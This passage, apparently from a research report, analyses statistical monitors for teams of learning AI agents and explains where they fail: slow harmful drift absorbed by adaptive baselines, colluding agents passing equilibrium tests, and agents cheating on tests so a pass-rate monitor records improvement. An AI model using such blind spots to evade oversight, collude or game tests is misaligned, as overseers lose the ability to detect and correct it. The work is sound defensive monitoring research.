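If the baseline is the average of the last 200 steps and the readings shift by two standard deviations, the gap between the new level and the baseline is two standard deviations at first, one after 100 steps and zero after 200. By then the window contains only readings from after the change, so the chart treats the new level as normal.

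The signal fades faster than this because mixing old and new readings increases the window's standard deviation, which widens the limits. Halfway through the two-sigma example, the window's standard deviation is √(1 + ¼ × 2²), or 1.41 times its original value. The remaining gap of 1 original standard deviation is therefore only 0.71 of the window's current standard deviation.

A Shewhart chart with a fixed baseline takes 44 readings on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, and it continues to raise alarms for as long as the shift lasts. With a 200-step adaptive baseline, the chance of any alarm before the baseline absorbs the shift is about 62%, ignoring errors in estimating the baseline. With no shift, the chance of a false alarm in those 200 steps is about 42%.

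CUSUM does better, but its signal also disappears if it measures deviations from the same window, because the amount added at each step shrinks along with the gap. For a shift of one standard deviation, with k = 0.5, h = 5 and noise ignored, the total passes the threshold after about 11 steps, nearly as fast as with a fixed baseline. It peaks near 20 after about 90 steps and is back at zero before step 200. An operator who missed the alarm and checked the chart later would find nothing unusual.

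An adaptive baseline therefore separates sudden changes from gradual ones, whether they are good or bad. A better search tool could trigger an alarm by improving every agent's answers overnight. A slow change, even a hostile one, can go unnoticed because the baseline moves with it.

### What the theory proves

Helm and colleagues describe a trade-off between learning and security: a fixed baseline raises alarms at legitimate learning, while an adaptive one can miss slow harmful changes. They prove the absorption result for independent readings whose distribution shifts without changing shape. With further assumptions about how agents' behaviour affects the iso-mirror, they prove that some slow harmful changes barely affect an adaptive chart's alarm rate.

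A fixed chart fails once learning moves the mean beyond its limits. If readings are normally distributed and the limits are set at three standard deviations, about half of all readings fall outside the limits when learning moves the mean by three standard deviations, and 84% do when it moves the mean by four.

The theorem includes a failure and a success for each baseline, but the proof covers only the failures. The fixed chart's success is detecting harmful drift, which can be true only if the drift moves the charted number past the limits. The adaptive chart's success is tolerating learning, but the evidence for this comes from the simulation. The theory assumes that readings from a healthy group all follow one distribution, which excludes learning.

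The broadest claim, which is a conjecture, is that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and detect every adversary's drift. This seems plausible for a monitor that tracks only how the agents' answers move, but less clear for one with other information. When harm built up slowly in the simulation, the agents' accuracy declined while the chart raised few alarms, so a chart of accuracy might have revealed the problem.

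The researchers acknowledge that successive readings in the simulation weren't independent, but they expect the results to extend to some kinds of dependent data. They also fitted the map and the iso-mirror to each complete run, so the number at any step depended partly on later answers. A live monitor would have to fix the map using an early reference period, and any trouble in that period would distort the map.

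Calling a language model would have cost too much for the repeated runs, some of which had up to 100,000 agents, so the researchers replaced the model with a simple rule. Under this rule, an agent generally repeats the answer in its memory or says it doesn't know. Small runs with the rule looked much like those with the model. But the rule leaves out planning, tool use and any judgement about whether another agent's answer makes sense.

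### Charting departures from expected learning

If an operator knows how learning should proceed, a chart can track the residual, which is the difference between actual and expected behaviour. Suppose earlier teams that received a new tool cut their error rate from 20% to 10% over their first 200 tasks. A team that stayed at 20% would look steady on an ordinary chart, whether its baseline was fixed or adaptive. A residual chart would show the team 10 percentage points above the expected rate by task 200.

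*Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, gives the general form of CUSUM for this situation. Each reading adds

log[f₁(xₜ | earlier readings) / f₀(xₜ | earlier readings)].

The operator has to know how likely each reading is, given the ones before it, both in healthy learning and after a harmful change.

An expected trend fitted to the group's own recent data is another adaptive baseline, and it will absorb a slow harmful trend. A trend from earlier healthy runs avoids this problem. Reinforcement-learning researchers can produce such runs by training the same team many times, but successful teams may still behave differently from one another. For example, one speaker and listener might use a certain message for red while another pair uses it for blue, so their rewards could follow a common trend while their messages didn't. Language-model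 agents that learn from live customers can't repeat the same history.

Residuals can also drift when nothing is wrong. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied five detectors of this kind for industrial control systems, using data from a water-treatment testbed. They set each detector's threshold so that 1% of normal training readings exceeded it. In later normal operation, four of the detectors exceeded their thresholds 78% to 80% of the time, and the fifth did so 1.3% of the time. Learning agents would probably be harder to predict than a water-treatment plant.

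### Keeping a fixed reference

An operator can also run a fixed chart beside the adaptive one. The adaptive chart catches sudden changes, while the fixed chart shows how much the group's behaviour has changed in total. If only the fixed chart raises an alarm, the change was probably gradual, and someone has to judge whether the new behaviour is acceptable. If it is, the operator can make it the fixed chart's new reference.

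Comparing the group's current behaviour with a period when it was known to be healthy, and having a reviewer assess the difference, keeps the baseline from automatically accepting a large gradual change. The reviewer must be able to recognise harm, because the comparison doesn't show which changes are harmful. A group that learns quickly would need frequent reviews.

Shi and colleagues tested how updating a baseline affects detection in 15 combinations of detector and dataset. They compared the original baseline with one that they refitted every hour to a 12-hour window, pausing the updates while alarms were unusually frequent. The average AUC was 0.751 without updating and 0.759 with it, but individual combinations changed much more. Updating raised the AUC of one from 0.45 to 0.79 and lowered that of another from 0.89 to 0.52. Pausing the updates didn't always keep a long attack out of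 the baseline.

The researchers then updated only where readings had stayed far from the original baseline, which raised the average AUC to 0.809. Updating improved four of the seven combinations this rule selected and would have made all eight of the others worse. But the rule used each complete recording, which a live monitor wouldn't have, and it can misclassify a long attack as harmless drift. It also transferred poorly to short industrial batches, where updating helped in only 5 of the 17 selected recordings.

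Another option is to keep a fixed baseline only for behaviour that learning shouldn't change. In the simulation by Helm and colleagues, 40 of the 50 questions had permanent answers. Once the agents had learned those answers, a chart tracking them against a fixed baseline should have stayed steady while the agents learned about everything else, and moved if an agent began answering wrongly. Helm and colleagues didn't test this.

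*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) offers some support from single models. The study fine-tuned copies of two open models on medical advice. Some copies received only correct advice, while others received advice that was partly or entirely harmful in ways that were hard to spot. The study measured traits including self-interest, acceptance of human oversight and compliance with harmful requests. Harmful advice shifted the models far more towards self-interest and compliance than correct advice did. A single overall score would have missed the change because only some of the traits were affected.

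The iso-mirror is also a single summary, so it could have the same weakness. Charting each trait separately would help, but the operator has to know in advance which traits should stay fixed.

### Alarming only when measured harm rises

Sometimes an operator doesn't mind how agents change as long as their results stay good. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a test for this case. The operator chooses a loss with a fixed range, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk is the expected loss. The operator also chooses a tolerance ε, the largest increase in risk they will accept.

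From a sample of results with known outcomes, the test calculates an upper bound U on the original risk. After each new result, it calculates a lower bound Lₜ on the average risk since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when

Lₜ > U + ε.

The lower bounds form a confidence sequence, meaning that all of them hold at once with a chosen probability. The operator can therefore check after every result while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. By contrast, a control chart with a finite ARL0 will eventually raise a false alarm.

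In one of their simulations, a sample of 1,000 results put U about 2.5 percentage points above the estimated risk. With that margin, if a team normally gets 10% of answers wrong and the tolerance is 5 points, the alarm line would be 17.5%, so a rise to 15% would count as harmless. If the error rate were 30% from the start of monitoring, a single check would typically need about 50 results to confirm that the rate was above 17.5%. The test needs more because its bounds have to hold at every step.

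The apparent size of a change can be a poor guide to the damage it does. Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried the method on a network that reads handwritten digits. They blurred the images, drew zigzags over them or shifted them slightly. The shift looks the least serious to a person, but it was the only distortion that consistently harmed accuracy. For a second network, which classifies photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

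This approach suits learning agents because the operator doesn't have to predict how they will learn, and the guarantee still holds if the risk drifts. But the operator needs a measure of harm, a tolerance for it, results from a healthy period, and the true outcomes of at least some later tasks. Those outcomes can arrive late.

The monitor must also use the right measure of harm. In Vaid's networks, cheating made more submissions pass their tests, so a monitor that counted failed tests as harm would have recorded an improvement. Rare disasters also barely change the average loss. If one task in 1,000 ends with a deleted database, counted as a loss of 1, the average rises by only 0.001.

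Averaging since the start can make detection very slow. Suppose a team gets 10% of its first 1,000 answers wrong and 30% of them after that. After m more answers, its average error rate is

(100 + 0.3m)/(1,000 + m),

which passes 17.5% only when m exceeds 600. After 10,000 good answers, it would take 6,000 bad ones.

A solution that Podkopaev and Ramdas describe is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any test does. If each test has a false-alarm probability of 0.001, ARL0 is at least 1,000 results. The operator gives up the guarantee against ever having a false alarm, but a long good record no longer hides a new problem. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) takes a related approach to harmful shifts and shows that the expected delay shrinks as the increase in risk grows.

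The guarantee also assumes independent results, which agents that copy each other's mistakes wouldn't produce.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) presents a method that estimates harm from a substitute measure when the true outcomes are unknown. It monitors models that keep adapting after deployment, which makes them more like learning agents. Its detection delays were not much longer than those of a monitor with true outcomes, but the paper warns that they may still be too long where late detection has serious consequences. Checking that the substitute reflects real harm also requires some true outcomes.

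### Ignoring a known harmless change

A monitor can ignore a harmless change if the operator knows what that change looks like. *Quickest Change Detection with Confusing Change* (Chen, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) uses three distributions: f₀ for normal readings, f_C for readings after the harmless change and f_B for readings after the bad one. It combines two CUSUM totals. The first adds up log(f_B/f₀), which compares the bad change with normal behaviour, and the second adds up log(f_B/f_C), which compares it with the harmless change.

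In one of their simulations, normal readings have a mean of 0. A harmless change moves the mean to 1, and a bad one moves it to 0.5. The standard deviation is always 1. The table shows the average amount each reading adds to the two totals before any reset at zero.

| Readings come from | Bad against normal | Bad against harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour | −0.125 | +0.375 |
| The harmless change | +0.375 | −0.125 |
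| The bad change | +0.125 | +0.125 |

Only the harmful change makes both totals rise. But raising an alarm once both have passed their thresholds can still cause false alarms, because the second total also rises during normal behaviour. When a harmless change arrives, the second total may already be so high that the first passes its threshold before the second falls back below its own.

Chen and colleagues offer two solutions. S-CuSum starts the second total only after the first passes its threshold. J-CuSum runs both totals from the beginning but resets the second to zero whenever the first returns to zero. Both keep the average time to a false alarm at least as long as a chosen value, γ, whether the group stays normal or undergoes the harmless change. In this simulation, either CUSUM used alone had very long detection delays when set to match their false-alarm rates. J-CuSum detected the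 harmful change faster than S-CuSum in all the simulations.

The theory shows what it costs to ignore the harmless change. When false alarms are rare, no method can have a worst-case average delay much below

log γ / min(D₀, D_C),

where D₀ and D_C are the Kullback-Leibler divergences of the bad distribution from the normal and harmless ones. Both are 0.125 in the example, so with γ = 1,000 the minimum is about 55 readings. The upper bound for both methods is about twice that.

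The delay grows quickly as the two changes become more alike. If the harmless change moved the mean to 0.6 instead of 1, D_C would be 0.005 and the minimum delay about 1,400 readings. If learning and harm produced exactly the same readings, D_C would be zero and no number of readings would distinguish them, so the operator would have to measure something else.

The method assumes independent readings, three known distributions and a single change, and learning agents rarely meet these assumptions. A group that learns continually goes through many harmless changes, and a harmful one may follow any of them. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Lau and Tay that allows one kind of change to follow the other, but only for a restricted set of distributions. The method is better suited to a planned change, such as a model update that the operator has already tried on a separate team to measure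 its normal effects.

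## Can agents be tested against a rule instead of their past?

A monitor needs no baseline if the operator can state how the agents ought to behave. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) tests whether agents' choices are consistent with such a standard. Its main standard is the Nash equilibrium from game theory, in which each agent chooses independently and none could raise its own average payoff by switching alone to a different action.

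Suppose two selling agents each set a high or a low price every day. The table shows one seller's payoff on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Rival's price is high | Rival's price is low |
|---|---|---|
| Own price is high | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Own price is low | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Each agent earns more by charging the low price whatever its rival does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge the low price. If both charge the high price, each could gain 0.2 a day by switching alone. A test of equilibrium play checks for such gains. The agents can change their messages, demand forecasts or tools without affecting the result, as long as neither could gain by changing its price.

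### Betting against the rule

For each agent and each alternative action, let X be the payoff the agent earned in a round minus the payoff the alternative would have earned against the same choices by the others. In equilibrium, X averages zero or more. The monitor bets that it doesn't. It starts with an imaginary dollar and multiplies its money each round by

1 − λX,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. The money grows when the alternative would have done better and shrinks when it would have done worse. If the agents are in equilibrium, the factor averages at most 1, so the bet can't be expected to make a profit. Each factor is an e-value, a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. The running product of the factors is the monitor's winnings.

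Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often luck alone can produce large winnings. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that one dollar ever grows to b dollars is at most 1/b. For example, if a gambler stops on reaching 80 dollars, the gambler's expected money is at least 80 times the chance of getting there. It also can't exceed the original dollar, so that chance is at most 1/80. Because the inequality covers all future rounds together, the operator can check after every round without adding to the risk of a false alarm.

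Two agents with two actions each give four alternatives to bet on. For a total false-alarm probability of 5%, the threshold is 4/0.05 = 80. If both sellers always charge the high price, X for the low price is −0.2 every day. With λ = 0.2, the winnings grow by 4% a day and pass 80 on day 112.

A larger bet of λ = 1 would pass 80 on day 25, but a single round with X = 1 would wipe out the winnings for good. Gauthier and colleagues show that the best λ against the least favourable payoffs equals the size of the gain the agents are missing. An operator rarely knows that size, but can instead spread the dollar evenly over all values of λ. For these sellers, the spread bet passes 80 on day 34.

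### How long detection takes

For the spread bet, the paper proves that the expected detection time is at most

12 [ln b + ln(4/η) + ln(3/2)] / η²,

where η is the average gain per round from the best alternative. With b = 80 and η = 0.2, this is about 2,300 rounds. If the operator knows η, a second bound gives about 1,000.

These upper bounds are loose. The sellers' payoffs never vary, which makes detection easy, but detection is much faster than the bounds even when payoffs vary as much as possible. The alternative's payoff is then 1 higher in 60% of rounds and 1 lower in the other 40%, and a direct calculation gives an average detection time of about 220 rounds with λ = 0.2 and roughly 300 with the spread bet. The bounds are more useful as a guide to scaling, since halving the missed gain roughly quadruples the detection time.

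In experiments with a two-player, two-action game, Gauthier and colleagues made one deviation worth 0.05 per round. At a 5% error rate and λ = 0.1, detection took about 911 rounds on average, compared with a bound of about 44,000 for the spread bet. They also simulated equilibrium play 300 times in each of 12 settings. The false alarm rate stayed below the chosen limit in every setting, and the highest was 15.3% against a limit of 20%.

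### Reporting several violations at once

The threshold rises with the number of alternatives, which slows detection in large groups. Gauthier and colleagues therefore also control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported violations that are false. With m alternatives and an error level α, their method reports k violations once at least k of the winnings have reached m/(kα). For the two sellers, reporting one violation still requires winnings of 80, but reporting two requires only 40 each. With λ = 0.2, both sellers' winnings reach 40 on day 95, so the alarm comes 17 days earlier.

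If every agent complies, any report is false, so the chance of ever making a report is still at most α. The guarantee is weaker only when some agents do break the rule, because a few false reports can then accompany the true ones.

The researchers tested this on 20 players of rock-paper-scissors, each playing against all the others. Fifteen chose evenly among the three actions, and five chose rock 60% of the time. Detection took an average of 2,025 rounds when the method limited the chance of any false report to 20%, and 1,248 when it limited the false discovery rate to 20%. Setting aside the first 50 rounds to pick the ten most promising alternatives cut these averages to 1,438 and 802.

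Most of the alarms flagged players who were choosing evenly among rock, paper and scissors. These alarms were correct, because rock was so common that such a player could gain about 0.05 per round by always choosing paper. But an operator who investigated the flagged players would usually be looking at the wrong ones, because the test finds agents that could gain by changing strategy, not necessarily those that disturbed the equilibrium.

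### Testing against a target policy

An operator who knows how each agent should choose can test that directly. The factor is then

(probability of the action under a suspected policy) / (probability under the target policy).

If the target policy is to choose evenly and the suspected policy is to play rock 60% of the time, each rock multiplies the winnings by 1.8 and any other action multiplies them by 0.6. With 20 players and the same 20% error level, the threshold is 100. By the paper's bound for this test, a given biased player would reach it in at most 35 rounds on average, and the alarm would identify that player. This assumes the operator guessed the bias correctly. An unsure operator can divide the dollar among several suspected policies, which adds a modest delay.

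Gauthier and colleagues use this version for stochastic games, in which the agents' actions change their surroundings. Testing for equilibrium there would require knowing how the rest of the game would have gone after every alternative action. In one of their games, three predators hunt a prey on a grid. The target policy was to move at random, but one predator sometimes chased the prey. How often it did so was unknown, so the monitor split its dollar among five guesses. In a sample game where the predator followed the chasing policy 60% of the time, the winnings passed the threshold of 20 after eight moves. Two moves later they had fallen to 4.5, but the alarm is still valid because the guarantee covers the first crossing.

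### Violations that begin later

These tests check whether agents have been breaking the rule since monitoring began. Gauthier and colleagues distinguish this from change-point detection, where agents may comply for a long time before they start breaking the rule. In that case, a long good record can greatly delay detection, as it does with an error rate averaged since the start. Suppose an agent's usual tool beats the alternative by 0.2 per round for 1,000 rounds. A teammate then changes its behaviour, the alternative becomes better by 0.2, and the agent fails to switch. With λ = 0.2, the winnings have shrunk to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ dollars by the time of the change. It takes about 1,150 more rounds for them to reach 80 dollars, compared with 112 for a test started at the change.

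Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new bet at every step. The monitor receives an extra dollar each round and adds it to its existing winnings before betting:

Mₜ = (Mₜ₋₁ + 1)(1 − λXₜ), starting from M₀ = 0.

M now settles at 24 during the good rounds instead of shrinking towards zero. To cover four alternatives, the operator can average their totals and raise an alarm when the average reaches 1,000, so one total can trigger it by reaching 4,000. In the example, reaching 4,000 takes 112 rounds, however long the good record was.

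The guarantee on false alarms follows from the amount staked. By round t, the monitor has received t dollars, and it can't expect to profit while the rule holds. Its expected total at the alarm is therefore at most the expected number of rounds until the alarm. Since the total at the alarm is at least 1,000, ARL0 is at least 1,000 rounds. The drawback, as with Podkopaev and Ramdas's restarted tests, is that false alarms may now recur.

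CUSUM has the same structure. Replacing M + 1 with the larger of M and 1, and using the likelihood ratio as the factor, gives CUSUM before taking logarithms. More generally, *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) reports a proof that a slightly relaxed form of e-detector can represent any procedure with a guaranteed ARL0.

An e-detector needs much less than a full model of the data. Suppose the rule is that the next submission has at most a 10% chance of cheating, whatever has happened so far. A suitable factor from Shin and colleagues is 1 + λ(x/0.1 − 1), where x is 1 for a cheat and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.2, a cheat multiplies the total by 2.8 and an honest submission multiplies it by 0.8. The guarantee holds however the actual rate varies below 10%. If the rate jumps to 30% and submissions are independent from then on,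 the total reaches an alarm threshold of 1,000 after at most 52 submissions on average.

The ceiling has to hold "whatever has happened so far." When defects cluster, as in Mousavi and Reynolds's data, the chance of a defect would sometimes exceed a ceiling set at the long-run rate, even when nothing had changed. With a correlation of 0.1, the operator would have to raise the ceiling from 1% to 10.9%, which would hide most real increases in the defect rate.

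Shin and colleagues compared their e-detector with other methods at detecting a rise in a probability from 50% to 60%, with a target ARL0 of 500. A CUSUM given the new probability had a worst average delay of 91 readings, and a method that estimated it had one of 124. The e-detector's delay was between these two. It used the ready-made threshold of 500, while the others needed simulations to find theirs.

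The framework can also detect when two agents' outputs become dependent, and it doesn't require a model of either output. This would suit the example of the software reviewers, in which one starts copying the other. Shin and colleagues know of no powerful method for detecting the opposite change, from dependence to independence, when nothing else is known about the outputs. Hotelling's T-squared, by contrast, is good at detecting a loss of dependence.

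### False discoveries in continual monitoring

Restarted bets complicate the control of false discoveries. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that any method with a finite ARL0 has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%. Even if the first false alarm takes 10,000 readings on average, the method will eventually raise one when no agent has changed, and every change it reports then will be false.

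One solution is to give later bets less money so that the total stake stays at one dollar. If the bet that begins at reading j gets a stake of 1/[j(j + 1)] dollars, the ordinary guarantee holds again. But for a change at reading 1,000, the bet that starts there must grow about a million times more than if it had started with a full dollar. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes the same difficulty, with strict control causing long delays in detecting late changes.

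Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise called error over patience, which divides the error rate by the expected monitoring time. An operator who will monitor 100 agents for up to 400 readings and wants a false discovery rate of at most 5% sets α to 0.05/400. The operator can then report one agent if its total reaches 800,000, or ten if each total reaches 80,000. For agents that shift by half a standard deviation, the logarithm of the total grows by about 0.125 per reading, so reaching these thresholds takes about 109 and 90 readings. The guarantee holds even if the agents depend on each other, but each agent's bets must remain fair given what all the others have done.

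### What the rule doesn't cover

Learning can still trigger a test against a rule. Agents that are learning miss some gains until they reach an equilibrium, so the test may correctly report a violation that the operator doesn't mind. The operator can wait until learning has settled, or allow some tolerance by adding a small amount to X each round.

Gauthier and colleagues also assume that the agents draw their actions independently each round from a fixed joint strategy, which learned agents rarely do. The limit on false alarms requires only the weaker condition that, given everything so far, no alternative is expected to do better in the next round. Agents could therefore move from one equilibrium to another without violating this condition. The bounds on detection time do rely on a fixed strategy. Yao Xie considers guarantees that hold at every step a natural fit for language models, because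 people query the models repeatedly and use their outputs selectively.

A more serious obstacle is that the monitor has to work out what an agent would have earned from an action it didn't take. A payoff table makes this easy to calculate for the sellers, but nobody has such a table for a team of language-model agents writing software. The target-policy test doesn't need payoffs, but it does need the correct probability of each action.

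The basic test can also miss a change in joint behaviour. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors secretly coordinate so that their choices always match, with each action equally common. Neither could gain by always choosing paper, so the test doesn't detect the coordination. Gauthier and colleagues describe a stricter standard, correlated equilibrium, in which no player could gain by switching even after learning its own assigned action. A test of that standard would detect the coordination, because a player assigned rock would know the other had rock too and could win with paper.

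Agents can satisfy a standard and still do harm. If two reviewers earn a reward whenever their verdicts match, approving everything is a Nash equilibrium, because a reviewer who alone starts rejecting faulty code loses the reward. Whether colluding agents pass also depends on which equilibrium the operator tests for. The two sellers fail the daily test because each could gain 0.2 today by cutting its price. But if a cut would make the rival charge the low price for good, the seller would also lose 0.3 on every later day. Sellers who care enough about the future would then keep their prices high, and their collusion would pass a test for equilibrium in the repeated game.

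### Systems with a rule to test

The best candidates are systems whose designers have specified the correct behaviour. Gauthier and colleagues suggest risk policies in automated trading and coordination rules for self-driving cars, though they test neither. Software that must pick 10% of transactions at random for an audit has a target policy. An auction has known rules for turning bids into payments, but a monitor would also need to know how much each bidder values the goods.

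If a policy forbids an action outright, no statistics are needed, because the action has zero probability under the target and one occurrence proves a violation. Gauthier and colleagues had to give every move in their simulated soccer game a probability of at least 1% so that a single zero-probability move wouldn't end the test at once.

An operator of a team of language-model agents can usually write down only part of what matters. "Never tamper with the tests" is a clear rule, and so is a limit on how often agents break it, although someone still has to recognise each breach. "Do useful work honestly" doesn't specify any payoffs or probabilities to test against. The operator could record how often a healthy team uses each tool and make those frequencies the target policy, but this would again be a fixed baseline, and agents would depart from it through ordinary learning.

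## How many alarms can people handle?

Suppose an operator runs 256 agents, the size of one of Vaid's networks, and gives each agent its own two-sided CUSUM. If each agent produces one reading a minute, the charts process 368,640 readings a day. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, each chart gives a false alarm every 465 readings on average (its ARL0), so the operator gets about 793 false alarms a day, or about one every two minutes.

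As with a single chart, a higher threshold reduces this number and adds little delay. The table uses Siegmund's approximation for the higher thresholds. Readings come once a minute, so the last two columns also give the waits in minutes.

| Threshold h | ARL0 of each chart | False alarms a day, whole team | ARL1, shift of 1 standard deviation | ARL1, shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 465 | 793 | 10 | 38 |
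| 6.7 | 2,560 | 144 | 14 | 62 |
| 8.9 | 23,040 | 16 | 18 | 101 |
| 11.7 | 368,640 | 1 | 24 | 164 |

Cutting false alarms from 793 a day to one delays the detection of a shift of one standard deviation by only about 13 minutes. The same reduction quadruples the wait for a shift of half a standard deviation, to 164 readings. Retuning the chart to k = 0.25 would shorten that wait to about 83 readings with the same number of false alarms.

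### When the exchange gets worse

These figures assume independent readings. If half of each reading's deviation carries over to the next (φ = 0.5), false alarms are more frequent to begin with, and each extra unit of h multiplies ARL0 by only about 1.4, compared with 2.7 for independent readings. Raising h from 5 to 11.7 then cuts false alarms about ninefold instead of 793-fold. Dependence between agents leaves the expected number of false alarms unchanged but makes them arrive in bunches, because one odd batch of requests can set off many charts at once.

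Errors in the baseline also increase false alarms, and the increase is proportionally larger at higher thresholds. If the operator estimates each agent's mean from 100 normal readings, the 256 charts with h = 11.7 will produce seven or eight false alarms a day instead of one, even if the standard deviations are known exactly. Most of them will come from a few agents whose estimated means happen to be far off. At h = 5, the same errors raise the number of false alarms by only about a third.

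### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one agent in the team undergoes a real change every ten days, and the charts catch every change. With one false alarm a day, the operator gets ten false alarms for each real one. With 793 a day, the operator gets about 7,900 for each real one.

The same thing happens when a monitor checks finished tasks. If 10 of 10,000 tasks a day are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 9 harmful tasks and about 100 harmless ones, so only 8% of its alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.09%. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, credits Axelsson with formalising this argument for computer security and describes it as still a main cause of alert fatigue two decades later.

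*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U, 2026) cites a security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01% came from true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched a detection rule but had an ordinary business explanation. Agents that learn could easily produce many alarms of this second kind.

Base rates can also make a useless monitor look good. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) simulated a monitor that interrupts coding agents when they seem to be stuck in a loop. On one dataset, 86% of its alarms were on runs that failed, and on another, 16%. But its lift, the ratio of that share to the share of all runs that failed, was 1.02 on the first dataset and 1.00 on the second. The monitor was hardly better than interrupting runs at random, and the gap between 86% and 16% reflects how often the agents failed. It caught every failure on the second dataset,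 but with a lift of 1.00, this means it interrupted practically every run.

### Alarm counts in hospitals

Intensive-care units have long had too many alarms. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports that monitors in five units produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients in 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 187 per bed per day were audible, or about one every eight minutes. Specialist nurses reviewed 12,671 alarms that signalled an abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false.

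Even the correct alarms seldom required action. Of 168 alarms that correctly identified ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

Later counts vary widely. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites about 820 alarms per patient per day, with more than 80% needing no action. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research that counted 950 to 987 a day but classed only 15.3% as false. Much of the disagreement could come from definitions. A children's hospital study found that 76% of intensive-care alarms correctly described the patient's condition, but only 13% required action. A researcher could therefore count either 24% or 87% of the same alarms as bad, depending on the definition.

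### Does a flood of alarms slow people down?

To find out how many alarms people can handle, we need to measure how they respond as well as count the alarms. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) did this in the children's hospital study, *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and timed how long each took to check on a patient when a potentially critical alarm sounded with no staff in the room. They then compared these times with the number of alarms needing no action that the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. The table shows the average response times from their statistical model.

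| Alarms needing no action in the past two hours | Intensive care, minutes | General ward, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 |

Response times roughly tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. The difference between the middle and top groups wasn't statistically significant in either place, and the top intensive-care group contained only 27 alarms. The sample was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were, and a nurse with a very sick patient may hear more alarms and have less time to answer them. Or a nurse who has just checked a patient five times may have good reason to think the sixth alarm can wait.

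*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect on responses to the most severe alarms. The study covered 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132 seconds. An extra 100 alarms an hour was associated with a delay of less than one second for the most severe alarms and about 21 seconds for the others. When alarms increase, staff seem to keep responding quickly to the most severe ones and take longer over the rest. However, confirming an alarm is quicker than examining a patient, and the researchers couldn't tell which alarms were false.

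Neither study randomly assigned people to hear more alarms, so neither proves that the alarms caused the delay. Bonafide and colleagues cite psychology experiments in which people exposed to many false alarms quickly learned to ignore them or respond more slowly. Those experiments make a causal effect in hospitals plausible, but its size is uncertain.

Training seems to help only somewhat. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that nurses dealt effectively with 38.9% of intensive-care alarms before receiving a manual on alarm management and 46.9% afterwards. They still silenced, ignored, delayed or switched off more than half. The research base is also small. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review by Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues of how alarms affect these nurses, draws on 13 articles.

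### Limits in control rooms

Chemical plants and refineries have done more than hospitals to set numerical limits on alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' institution, draws on the main international standards. It recommends an average of about one alarm per ten minutes for each operator's console, on the grounds that an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. It rates an average above two as poor. More than ten alarms in ten minutes count as a flood, and a plant should spend less than 1% of its time in one.

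These limits are rules of thumb. According to the trade magazine *Chemical Engineering*, the targets come largely from the experience of companies on the committees that wrote the standards. The magazine gives 12 alarms an hour, twice the recommended average, as the most an operator can manage over the long term.

According to the IChemE Safety Centre's *ISC Safety Lore*, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last ten minutes before the 1994 refinery explosion at Milford Haven in Wales, which injured 26 people. At that rate, operators cancelled alarms as a nuisance without necessarily recognising what they meant.

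The team of 256 agents with h = 5 would produce more than five false alarms per ten minutes, enough to occupy five or six consoles at the recommended rate. Raising h to 6.7 would bring the average down to one per ten minutes. But a person who has to read an agent's messages and check its code may well need half an hour per alarm. One reviewer could then handle 16 alarms in an eight-hour day. Limiting alarms to that rate would require h = 8.9, assuming that every alarm is false and somebody else covers the night.

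The average also doesn't show how alarms can cluster. If every agent had its own chart, a single spreading problem, like the cheating in Vaid's networks, could set off dozens of alarms within minutes, just when the operator most needed to think.

*From Sentiment to Signal*, a proposal for monitoring intensive-care patients with AI, recommends agreeing on an alert budget with the staff before training the model. In its example, the model scores 20 patients six times a day, producing 120 scores. If staff will accept two alerts a day, the model may flag at most 1.7% of scores. If they also want at least one alert in three to need action, setting the threshold may not be enough to achieve that. For a team of agents, dividing the team's total readings per day by the acceptable number of false alarms per day gives the ARL0 each chart needs.

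### Security analysts and people who supervise agents

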